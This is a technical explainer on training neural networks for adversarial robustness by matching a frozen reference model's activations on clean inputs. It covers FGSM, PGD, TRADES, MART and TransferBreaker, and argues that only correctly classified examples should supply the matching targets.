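# Using a Model's Own Activations on Correctly Classified Data as Targets for Robustness Training

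## Activations, perturbations and the cost of robustness training

Activation matching trains an already trained neural network to be more robust, using the network's own internal computations as targets. When the network correctly classifies a photograph, each layer produces a long vector of numbers, called activations, on the way to the answer. Engineers keep a frozen copy of the network and record its activations on ordinary inputs. They then train a second copy to produce nearly the same activations on attacked, degraded or reworded versions of those inputs.

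Researchers have tried versions of this method on image classifiers, image encoders trained without labels, and language models, but no version has become standard. Four features recur in different combinations: targets taken from the model's own activations, matching at several layers, a filter that keeps only inputs the original model got right, and use in training.

### Layers and activations

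A deep network is a chain of functions. Let $x$ be the input. For a picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, $x$ is a list of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels, three colours each). Each layer transforms the output of the layer before it:

$$a_0 = x, \qquad a_\ell = \phi_\ell(a_{\ell-1}) \ \text{ for } \ell = 1, \dots, L, \qquad z = W a_L + b.$$

The vector $a_\ell$ is the activation of layer $\ell$. Papers also call it a hidden state, feature or representation. A typical $\phi_\ell$ multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

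The last step is a linear map from $a_L$ to $z$, a list with one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. Whatever the network has extracted from the image must therefore be recoverable from $a_L$ by weighted sums. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) rely on this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* when they treat the activations just before the final map as the complete set of features that a classifier uses. Because the last step is linear, two images with nearly the same final activation also get the same answer, unless the top two scores were almost tied.

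### Adversarial examples and corruptions

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, by optimization, so that the model errs. In the best-known case, which the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints, a classifier labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change that a person cannot see. The picture comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who made it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

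$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model with weights $\theta$ does worse on input $x$ with correct label $y$. The attack changes every pixel value by the same small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss according to the gradient.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a single weighted sum, $w^\top x$, to explain why such a small change matters. Adding a perturbation $\eta$ shifts the sum by $w^\top \eta$. If the attacker sets $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, the small shifts all have the same sign and add up to $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ the average size of a weight. With 3,072 inputs and $\epsilon = 8/255$ (eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file), the sum moves by about $96m$. Random noise of the same size mostly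 cancels out. Its typical effect grows only with the square root of $n$, so here it shifts the sum by about $1.7m$.

Their experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, fits this account. An unprotected network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped. A network trained with every pixel shifted randomly up or down by $\epsilon$ still misclassified 86.2%. Training on FGSM examples cut the error to 17.9%.

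That argument concerns one layer, but stretching compounds across layers. If layer $\ell$ can stretch the difference between two inputs by a factor of at most $K_\ell$, the whole chain can stretch it by at most $K_1 K_2 \cdots K_L$, so ten layers that each double a difference would multiply it by 1,024. Most changes are stretched far less than this bound allows, but an attacker who follows the gradient back through the whole chain is searching for the directions that the layers amplify.

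Corruptions are degradations, such as noise, blur, fog or compression, that are not designed to fool the model. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as average accuracy over the corruptions likely to occur in use. They contrast it with adversarial robustness, which is accuracy under the worst small perturbation an attacker can tailor to the classifier. Their test set ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption at five severity levels to the validation images of ImageNet, a large dataset with 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10.

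Hendrycks and Dietterich score a model by its mean corruption error, which is its error on the corrupted images relative to that of AlexNet, an early deep network. ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean images but had a mean corruption error of 77%, so progress on clean images had carried over only partly to corrupted ones. They also ask researchers not to train on the benchmark's corruptions, because earlier work they cite had found that a network fine-tuned on one kind of blur does not become robust to other kinds.

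### Adversarial training

The usual defence against adversarial examples is to train on them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximization is the attack. For each training example, it searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that increases the loss the most while changing no pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the perturbed examples. If the true inner maximum were small for an example, no allowed perturbation could fool the network on it.

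Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small FGSM steps and clips the total perturbation back to the allowed size after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the clipping. Training on CIFAR-10 used seven steps of size 2 and a total budget of 8, on the 0–255 brightness scale. When trained with a single FGSM step at large budgets, the network overfitted to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD.

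"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" gives fairly good evidence that PGD solves the inner problem well. Restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image produced tightly clustered final losses, with no extreme outliers. Still, one attack's failure doesn't prove that every attack would fail. Robust accuracy, the share of answers that stay right under attack, can only fall as the attack gets stronger. The paper's CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD.

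AutoAttack later became the standard test. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it as a combination of four attacks: two improved versions of PGD; FAB, which searches for minimal perturbations; and Square Attack, a random search that uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The settings are the same for every model, so researchers cannot make their defence look stronger by tuning the attack badly. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for such defences, ranks them using AutoAttack.

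### The price in clean accuracy

Robustness training lowers clean accuracy, the share of right answers on unchanged inputs. The network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% on CIFAR-10 with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Over the next six years, better methods raised robust accuracy but did not remove that loss. *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the activation-matching method ARREST, quotes clean accuracies of 95.37% for a normally trained network and 85.57% for one trained with AWP, then among the strongest methods. AWP raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 54.04%.

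The gap has since narrowed but not closed. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with normally trained ones. On CIFAR-10, with the usual budget of 8/255, the robust models averaged 7.59 points less clean accuracy than normal networks of the same or a closely related design. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the difference was 17.47 points, or 13.96 when only exact design matches were counted. The most robust CIFAR-10 model reached 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% on clean images, 5.9 points below the best normal classifier's clean accuracy. Part of the improvement comes from data. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes large gains from bigger training sets and high-quality synthetic images.

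The newest model in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024, and later results still show a tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports 87.54% clean accuracy and 51.76% under AutoAttack for WideResNet-28-10, which reaches about 96% clean accuracy with normal training. With the same architecture, *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports 94.56% clean accuracy but only 46.63% under attack at 8/255. When its training drew clean examples less often, clean accuracy fell to 94.19% and robust accuracy rose to 48.27%.

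*DIGN* (2026), a noise-based defence added to networks that are already robust, is at the opposite end, with 82.09% clean accuracy and 75.68% accuracy under AutoAttack. The robust figure calls for some caution because Wang and colleagues list randomization and input denoising among the older defences, most of which later failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

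One explanation for the accuracy lost in robustness training is that it has to discard patterns that normal training learns. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns useful but non-robust features, because they predict the label but a small perturbation can reverse them. To show that such features exist, they perturbed each training image slightly so that a normal classifier would assign it to some other class, and then relabelled it with that class. The whole dataset looked mislabelled to a person, but a network trained on it still did well on the ordinary, correctly labelled test images. If much of a normal network's accuracy comes from such features, a defence that prevents the network from using them will reduce its accuracy.

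The change is visible in the activations too. Suzuki and colleagues compared final-layer activations on clean CIFAR-10 test images using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity between a normally trained network and an adversarially trained one was 0.255. They attribute this to the different distributions of clean and adversarial images, but the effect is probably smaller than this figure suggests. The adversarially trained network started from random weights, and two networks that start from different random weights can't be expected to store the same information in the same coordinates, even when both train normally. A fairer comparison uses a network that started as a copy of the normally trained one and then trained on adversarial examples. Its similarity to the original was 0.753, which still shows drift, but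 much less.

Wang and colleagues argue that robustness requires a stable answer but not a stable internal representation. In their ideal network, moving an image part of the way towards its adversarial version moves every layer's activation the same fraction of the way towards its adversarial value, as long as the label doesn't change. Their evidence is indirect. They weakened the attacks on training images close to the boundary between two classes, and found that clean accuracy improved while robust accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that forcing full stability on borderline images has little benefit. The experiment does not test whether penalizing activation changes helps or hurts elsewhere, but it is a reason to doubt that a smaller activation gap is always better.

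### Fine-tuning, adapters and distillation

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained network, usually on new data and with small updates. Adversarial fine-tuning trains a normally trained network further on adversarial examples. The network starts with activations that already work on clean inputs, but the procedure itself doesn't prevent those activations from changing.

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) reduces the number of parameters trained during fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and learning a small correction. The network uses $W + BA$ in place of a weight matrix $W$, and only the narrow matrices $B$ and $A$ are trained. A rank-8 correction to a $1{,}000 \times 1{,}000$ matrix has 16,000 trainable parameters instead of a million. Removing the correction restores the original network exactly, which is convenient when the original also has to supply the targets.

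Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Engineers first used it to compress models by training a small student to imitate a large teacher. The student can copy the teacher's final scores or its activations. In activation matching, the student and the teacher start out as the same network, so matching the teacher only requires the student to keep the abilities it already had.

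A frozen copy of the original network, the reference model, provides target activations on clean inputs. A second copy is trained to produce similar activations on perturbed versions of those inputs. If its activations are close enough to the targets, the final linear map gives the same answer as it did for the clean input, and the network may become more robust while keeping more of its original accuracy.

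## The training objective, step by step

A single step of activation matching updates only the copy in training, called the adapted model:

1. Take a batch of clean inputs $x$ with their correct labels $y$.
2. Run the reference model on the clean inputs and keep its activations at the chosen layers.
3. Perturb the inputs to get $x'$, for instance with PGD or added noise.
4. Run the adapted model on $x'$ and read its activations at the same layers.
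5. Measure the distance between the two sets of activations and add it to the ordinary training loss.
6. Update the adapted model by gradient descent.

With a language model, the perturbation can be extra or altered text in the prompt, as in activation consistency training.

The reference activations for a fixed input never change, so engineers can in principle compute them once and save them. The final layer of ResNet-18 has 512 numbers per image, which comes to about 100 megabytes for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Saving all twelve layers of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with a separate vector for each image patch, would take over 300 gigabytes for the same images. Random cropping and flipping also change the clean input from one pass to the next, so the saved activations would no longer match it. It is often simpler to keep the frozen copy in memory and run it alongside the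 adapted model.

An early version of this loss used a separate network as the reference. In *Learning Robust Variational Information Bottleneck with Reference*, Qian, Chen and Huang (2021) trained a classifier on perturbed images to reproduce the last-hidden-layer activations of a network trained on clean images. Their classifier had to learn those activations from scratch, whereas an adapted model starts out with its target activations.

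### The loss and its extra terms

A general form of the loss is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\, \mathcal{L}(\theta, x', y) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell \in S} w_\ell \; d\big(a_\ell^{\theta}(x'),\ \mathrm{sg}[a_\ell^{0}(x)]\big) \Big].$$

- $\theta$ stands for the weights that training can change: all the adapted model's weights, or only its low-rank adapters.
- $\mathcal{L}(\theta, x', y)$ is the ordinary training loss on the perturbed input, or task loss.
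- $S$ is the set of matched layers, and $w_\ell$ sets how much layer $\ell$ counts.
- $a_\ell^{\theta}(x')$ is the adapted model's activation at layer $\ell$ on the perturbed input.
- $a_\ell^{0}(x)$ is the reference activation, which the frozen model computes on the clean input.
- $d$ is a distance measure, such as the squared Euclidean distance.
- $\lambda$ sets the strength of the matching loss relative to the task loss.
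- $\mathrm{sg}$ is the stop-gradient, which treats whatever is inside it as a constant.

The stop-gradient has no effect in this formula because the reference activation doesn't depend on $\theta$, but it matters a lot when the adapted model supplies its own targets. Training usually treats $x'$ as a constant too, so the weight update doesn't differentiate through the attack, even if the attack uses the adapted model's gradients to find $x'$.

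The task loss is useful even when the reference model already gives the right answer. The matching loss uses Euclidean distance, which treats all directions alike, but some changes in the activations affect the classification more than others of the same size. Suppose the last layer has only two numbers, which are the scores of two classes. A reference activation of $(2, 0)$ gives the correct class a lead of 2. The points $(1.3, 0.7)$ and $(2.7, 0.7)$ are equally far from it, but the lead is 0.6 at the first and still 2 at the second. The matching loss is the same for both, while the task loss is higher at the first. The task loss is also the only part of the formula that can train the model to do something the original couldn't.

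Two further penalties are common when the trainable part is an adapter:

$$\lambda_{\text{size}} \sum \|BA\|_F^2 \;+\; \lambda_{\text{clean}} \sum_{\ell \in S} w_\ell \; d\big(a_\ell^{\theta}(x),\ \mathrm{sg}[a_\ell^{0}(x)]\big).$$

The size penalty is the sum of the squared entries of every low-rank correction $BA$. Matching constrains the network only on the training inputs, so a large correction could fit those inputs while changing the network's behaviour elsewhere. Penalizing the product makes more sense than penalizing $B$ and $A$ separately, since multiplying $B$ by ten and dividing $A$ by ten leaves the correction unchanged.

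The clean-input penalty compares the two models on the same unperturbed input. An adapter is active on every input, so without this penalty it could learn to correct clean inputs for noise they don't contain. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao, 2026) combines both penalties with matching on corrupted images and uses no label-based task loss.

### Frozen and moving references

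The target doesn't have to come from a frozen copy. The adapted model can run on both $x$ and $x'$, and its current clean activation can serve as the reference:

$$d\big(a^{\theta}(x'),\ \mathrm{sg}[a^{\theta}(x)]\big).$$

The formulas below omit the layer index. Computing the targets with the model being trained saves the memory for a second network and lets the model change its clean activations when that helps the task. The drawback is that the targets change as the model trains.

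To compare the two references, split the distance to the frozen one into two parts:

$$a^{\theta}(x') - a^{0}(x) \;=\; \underbrace{a^{\theta}(x') - a^{\theta}(x)}_{\Delta,\ \text{perturbation gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{a^{\theta}(x) - a^{0}(x)}_{g,\ \text{drift gap}}.$$

The perturbation gap is how far the perturbation moves the adapted model's activation. The drift gap is how far training has moved the clean activation from its original value. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, use this split to analyse a defence for speech recognition. With squared distance, the matching loss expands to

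$$\|\Delta + g\|^2 = \|\Delta\|^2 + \|g\|^2 + 2\langle \Delta, g\rangle.$$

Take a reference activation of $(2, 0)$, a current clean activation of $(1.8, 0.2)$ and a perturbed activation of $(1.4, 0.8)$. The perturbation gap is $(-0.4, 0.6)$, the drift gap is $(-0.2, 0.2)$, and together they make $(-0.6, 0.8)$. The squared distance to the frozen reference is

$$1.00 = 0.52 + 0.08 + 0.40.$$

A loss that uses the current clean activation would be only 0.52. Most of the difference comes from the cross term, 0.40, because the perturbation moves the activation in nearly the same direction as the drift. The drift therefore accounts for almost half of the total, although its own term is only 0.08.

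The cross term can also be negative and offset both gaps. Suppose the clean activation had drifted to $(2.2, -0.2)$ and the perturbation then moved it by $(-0.2, 0.2)$. The perturbed activation would be $(2, 0)$, so the matching loss would be zero despite both shifts. The clean-input penalty would still detect the drift.

The gradient splits in the same way. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the perturbed activation $a^{\theta}(x')$ with respect to the weights. Then

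$$\nabla_\theta \|a^{\theta}(x') - a^{0}(x)\|^2 \;=\; 2J^\top \Delta \;+\; 2J^\top g.$$

The part with $\Delta$ is the gradient we would get by using the model's own clean activation as a stop-gradient target. Using the frozen reference instead adds the part with $g$. At the start of training, the adapted model is an exact copy of the frozen one, so $g$ is zero and both references produce the same update. The updates differ only once the adapted model's clean activations change.

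In the numerical example, if we ignore $J$ and apply a step of size 0.25 directly to the perturbed activation, $(1.4, 0.8)$ moves to $(1.6, 0.5)$ when the target is the model's own clean activation and to $(1.7, 0.4)$ when it is the frozen reference. If the targets stay fixed, further steps lead to $(1.8, 0.2)$ with the first target and $(2, 0)$ with the second.

Nafez and colleagues call the extra part a drift correction, which could be misleading. Since $J$ contains the derivatives at the perturbed input, the correction acts on the perturbed activation, and nothing in the formula directly returns the clean activation to its original value. The clean activation will often move back too because the same weights produce both, but only the clean-input penalty explicitly enforces this. Nafez and colleagues warn against reading the three terms of the expanded square as separate penalties.

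### Drift and collapse

When a model supplies its own targets, the matching loss is zero wherever the clean and perturbed activations coincide. If both are at $(1.8, 0.2)$, the loss is zero, and it stays zero if both move to $(1.5, 0.5)$. In the extreme case, called collapse, the network produces the same activation for every input. The perturbation gap is then zero, but the network is useless because its activations no longer distinguish between inputs.

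With a frozen reference, constant activations can't match every target. If two images have reference activations $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, the best constant is $(1, 1)$, which still has a squared distance of 2 from each. The task loss also penalizes this collapse. A classifier with constant activations gives every image the same scores, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy is 10% and its average cross-entropy, the usual task loss, can't fall below $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. Complete collapse is therefore unlikely if the task loss has a reasonable weight. Partial collapse, where the activations of different classes move closer together, is a more realistic worry.

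The task loss offers much less protection when labels are missing. *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers trained with labelled images from one source, such as shop photographs, and only unlabelled images from the source where they will be used, such as a webcam. If training only requires the same prediction for a clean image and its attacked version, the network can satisfy this by making the clean prediction wrong. Huang and colleagues instead freeze the normally trained classifier and use its predictions on clean images as the target for both versions. They also match activations, but only on clean images and at one layer.

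On Office-31, a benchmark with 31 kinds of object, one starting classifier had 88.2% clean accuracy and 34.7% accuracy under attack. Ordinary adversarial training lowered clean accuracy to 69.9% and raised accuracy under attack to 59.1%. TRADES, which penalizes differences between a network's own predictions on clean and attacked images, gave 78.8% and 63.9%. Training with the frozen teacher gave 88.0% and 87.4%.

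The last robust accuracy figure is hard to trust because, in some of the individual tests, accuracy was higher under attack than on clean images. A strong attack would prevent this, since it could always leave a misclassified image unchanged. The clean accuracies are better evidence, and they fell by 9 to 18 points when the network was trained to be consistent with itself but hardly at all when it was trained to match a fixed teacher.

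Without a stop-gradient, the loss between a clean and a perturbed activation has gradients with respect to both. In the numerical example, $(1.8, 0.2)$ and $(1.4, 0.8)$ would move towards each other and could meet at $(1.6, 0.5)$. If the two numbers are class scores, as before, the lead on the perturbed input would then grow from 0.6 to 1.1, but the lead on the clean input would shrink from 1.6 to 1.1.

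In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) call moving the perturbed activation towards the clean one "purification" and moving the clean activation towards the perturbed one "corruption". With the two-way loss, they found that the gradients of the matching and classification losses opposed each other for over 40% of the parameters. Training on the corruption part alone produced strong conflict between the gradients, while training on the purification part alone, as the stop-gradient does, reduced it.

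The two-way loss also produced something like partial collapse. Clean and adversarial activations had a cosine similarity of 0.9985, the highest of any method compared, but a two-dimensional plot showed less separation between the classes. AR-AT, the full method of Waseda and colleagues, had a similarity of only 0.9450 but much better accuracy. It uses the model's own current activations as targets, matches several late layers during training, and has no correctness filter.

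By itself, the stop-gradient improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack in only two of the four combinations of network and dataset. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it lowered clean accuracy from 82.93% to 82.47% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.50% to 45.21%. Waseda and colleagues give two reasons. Removing one direction of the gradient weakens the matching, and their clean and adversarial images shared batch normalization, which rescales activations using averages over the batch. The averages over both kinds of image together fitted neither. When training used separate averages for each kind, the stop-gradient raised clean accuracy from 84.35% to 85.51% and robust accuracy from 47.96% to 49.30%.

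They also suggest that methods with a separate teacher succeed partly because the teacher automatically blocks the corruption gradient. In their tests, the two-way loss did better when the clean and adversarial branches were separate networks than when they shared all their weights. A fair test of the frozen reference therefore has to compare it with a moving reference that already has a stop-gradient.

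### TransferBreaker: a direct comparison

Nafez and colleagues made this comparison on speech recognition. Organizations often take a public model, such as Whisper, fine-tune it on their own recordings and keep the result private. An attacker can still download the public original, craft adversarial audio against it and use that audio on the private model. The standard measure of damage is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript, and can exceed 100%. These attacks raised the word error rate of ordinary fine-tuned models from 16.4% to 92.6%, averaged over four models and three languages.

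Their defence, TransferBreaker, fine-tunes the model with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, x, y) + 4\,\mathcal{L}(\theta, x', y) + 2.5 \cdot \tfrac{1}{k}\,\|a^{\theta}(x') - a^{0}(x)\|_2^2,$$

where $k$ is the number of entries in the activation. The reference is the frozen public model. Matching happens only at the output of the encoder, the part of the network that turns sound into internal vectors, and no filter removes clips that the public model transcribes wrongly. For each training step, a coin flip chooses between two kinds of perturbation. One comes from an attack on the public model alone. The other starts with the public model's gradients and gradually gives more weight to those of the model in training.

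TransferBreaker reduced the average word error rate under attack to 27.8%, compared with 42.8% for standard adversarial fine-tuning. Its error rate on clean audio was also slightly lower, at 18.9% compared with 20.3%.

Nafez and colleagues trained three versions that differed only in the matching term, to isolate the effect of the reference. One had no matching, one used the model's own clean activation as the reference, with a stop-gradient, and one used the frozen public model. The table gives the word error rate and, after the slash, the character error rate (the same measure for single letters); lower is better for both.

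| Model and language | Audio | No matching | Own clean activation | Frozen public model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-Medium, Polish | Clean | 12.8 / 4.1 | 12.5 / 3.9 | 12.0 / 3.8 |
| | Attacked | 28.4 / 12.4 | 26.6 / 11.2 | 24.2 / 9.7 |
| Whisper-Medium, Portuguese | Clean | 15.9 / 5.3 | 15.5 / 5.0 | 15.1 / 4.8 |
| | Attacked | 26.0 / 10.9 | 24.0 / 9.5 | 21.7 / 8.2 |
| Wav2Vec2, Polish | Clean | 16.4 / 4.0 | 16.6 / 4.1 | 16.8 / 4.2 |
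| | Attacked | 26.5 / 7.8 | 25.9 / 7.5 | 24.8 / 6.9 |
| Wav2Vec2, Portuguese | Clean | 23.3 / 6.6 | 23.6 / 6.7 | 23.9 / 6.7 |
| | Attacked | 34.5 / 11.5 | 33.8 / 11.2 | 32.7 / 10.7 |

The methods rank in the same order under attack in all four cases. Using the model's own clean activations as targets lowers word error by 0.6 to 2.0 points, and using the frozen reference lowers it by another 1.1 to 2.4. Somewhat less than half of the benefit therefore comes from matching the model's own clean activations, and the rest comes from tying it to the original model. The results include no measure of variation across repeated runs, so a difference of 0.6 points means little on its own, but the consistent order is fairly convincing.

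On clean audio, the frozen reference improved Whisper by 0.8 points in both languages but made Wav2Vec2 worse by 0.4 to 0.6 points, possibly because some of Wav2Vec2's drift was useful. Before fine-tuning, the public Wav2Vec2 model had a word error rate of 18.8% on clean Polish, and ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 12.2%. A model can't improve that much without changing, and a frozen reference penalizes some of the change. This drawback should be smaller in image classification, where the original model is usually already accurate on the task.

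The comparison also favours the frozen reference because the attacker crafts the audio against the same public model that supplies the targets. Nafez and colleagues chose this reference partly for that reason. They didn't report results for the own-activation version against other attackers, so the ablation doesn't show whether the frozen reference would still do better against them.

Matching accounts for a fairly small part of TransferBreaker's improvement. For Whisper-Medium on Polish, the word error rate under attack was 44.0% after standard adversarial fine-tuning. Crafting the training perturbations against the public model, without matching, reduced it to 22.4%, and adding the matching loss reduced it to 19.5%. The full method scores worse on this attack, at 24.2%, because its mixed perturbations give up some protection against attacks crafted on the public model to gain protection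 against better-informed attackers.

One such attacker knows the defence and uses it to train a substitute model on other recordings. Against this attack, adding matching to the otherwise complete method lowered word error rates by 0.7 to 1.8 points, but the rates remained between 37% and 49%. When the attacker had full access to the fine-tuned model, TransferBreaker's word error rates were between 54% and 61%, about the same as for standard adversarial fine-tuning.

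A much smaller activation gap did not always lead to many fewer errors. Nafez and colleagues estimated the squared perturbation gap from the encoder's derivatives, with and without the matching loss. On Polish, matching reduced the estimated gap by about 66% for Whisper-Medium and about 90% for Wav2Vec2. Yet the word error rate under attack fell by 4.2 points for Whisper-Medium and only 1.7 for Wav2Vec2.

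Increasing the weight of the matching loss also had diminishing returns. For Whisper-Medium on Polish, weights of 0, 1, 2.5 and 5 gave word error rates under attack of 28.4%, 25.5%, 24.2% and 24.0%. On clean audio the rates were 12.8%, 12.4%, 12.0% and 12.7%, so raising the weight from 2.5 to 5 reduced errors under attack by only 0.2 points and reversed most of the improvement on clean audio.

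## Why only correctly classified examples should supply the targets

Without filtering, a frozen reference model supplies targets for every clean input, including those it misclassifies. If it labels a photograph of a dog as a cat, its activations lead to the answer "cat". The matching loss then trains the adapted model to answer "cat" on every perturbed version of the photograph, which makes its answers more consistent but still wrong.

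A correctness filter removes such targets. Let $m(x,y)$ be 1 if the reference model gives the clean input $x$ its correct label $y$, and 0 otherwise. The training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, x', y) \;+\; \lambda\, m(x,y) \sum_{\ell \in S} w_\ell \; d\big(a_\ell^{\theta}(x'),\ a_\ell^{0}(x)\big).$$

If the model misclassifies a clean input, that input supplies no target but stays in the batch, where the task loss still trains the model to label it correctly. If the reference model is frozen, engineers can check its answers once before training, unless random cropping keeps changing the clean inputs. The check requires labels or some other way to judge the answers. For language models, one version keeps only prompts that the original model already handles safely.

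### A worked example

Suppose again that the last layer has only two activations, the scores of two classes, and that the first class is correct. The reference model misclassifies the clean input, with an activation of $(0, 2)$. The perturbed input produces a tie, $(1, 1)$. With squared distance and $\lambda = 1$, gradient descent on the matching loss pushes the activation in the direction $(-2, 2)$, towards the wrong answer. The cross-entropy loss pushes it in the direction $(0.5, -0.5)$, towards the right answer, but only a quarter as hard.

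The two losses balance near $(0.39, 1.61)$, where the wrong class still leads by about 1.2. The correct class would lead only if $\lambda$ were below 0.25. If the reference activation had been $(2, 0)$, both losses would have pushed towards the correct class.

As an example, the reference model might classify 900 of 1,000 training images correctly. We can assume that the adapted model reaches every target it has, and that it learns from the task loss alone to classify half of the other images correctly under attack.

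| Images that supply targets | Reference right (900 images) | Reference wrong (100 images) | Total right under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 900 right | 0 right | 900 |
| Only those the reference model gets right | 900 right | 50 right | 950 |

Real training never matches its targets this exactly, but the count shows that the filter's direct benefit can't exceed the reference model's error rate on the training images, which is 10% here. The unfiltered model has the smaller activation gap, zero on all 1,000 images, but makes twice as many errors.

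### TRADES

The theory behind TRADES includes a correctness condition that its training loss omits. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}.$$

The natural error, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$, is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$, is the share that it gets right but that are close enough to the boundary between classes for an attack to push them across. Inputs misclassified without an attack therefore count only towards the natural error.

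The training loss is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{x'} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x), f(x')\big)\Big],$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's output and $\beta$ sets the strength of the second term. That term pulls the outputs on clean and attacked inputs together whether or not the clean answer is right. Dropping the condition is mathematically safe, since counting extra inputs can only raise an upper bound on the error. But it also penalizes some changes that would be improvements. With two classes, a perturbation that moves a misclassified input across the boundary makes the answer right, and TRADES penalizes this as well.

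TRADES also takes targets from misclassified examples, but the damage is probably limited because its targets change during training. Its first term trains the network on clean inputs with their correct labels, so a wrong clean prediction can become right, and the target changes with it. A frozen reference can't improve this way, so filtering matters more there. Leaving out the filter also has an advantage, because the second term then needs no labels and, as Zhang and colleagues point out, can use unlabelled images.

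In their CIFAR-10 tests with ResNet-18, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under twenty-step PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. They didn't report separate results for clean images the model classified correctly and incorrectly, so we can't tell how much of the lost clean accuracy comes from stabilizing mistakes.

### MART

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, point out that an adversarial example is by definition a changed version of an input that the model classified correctly. Adversarial training nevertheless attacks every training image. To see whether this matters, they trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with PGD and collected the 13% of training images that it got wrong, along with an equally large group that it got right. They then retrained the network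 several times, each time treating one of the two groups differently from the rest of the data:

- **No attack.** Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed reduced robustness drastically. Doing the same with the correctly classified group reduced it only slightly.
- **A weaker attack.** Using FGSM instead of PGD made almost no difference for the misclassified images but tended to reduce robustness for the correctly classified group.
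- **A stability penalty.** Penalizing the difference between the predictions on clean and attacked images helped in both groups, but more in the misclassified one.

Their method, MART, therefore applies the stability penalty mainly to images that the network gets wrong:

$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(p(x'), y\big) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big).$$

Here $p(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities, and $p_y(x)$ is the probability it gives the correct class. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. BCE, or boosted cross-entropy, adds to the usual loss a penalty on the most probable wrong class:

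$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(p(x'), y\big) = -\log p_y(x') - \log\big(1 - \max_{k \neq y} p_k(x')\big).$$

MART gives its stability penalty a weight of 0.05 when the network assigns the correct class a probability of 0.95 on the clean image, and a weight of 0.90 when that probability is 0.10. This is almost the opposite of a correctness filter, because the penalty gets the most weight on examples where the network gives the correct class a low probability.

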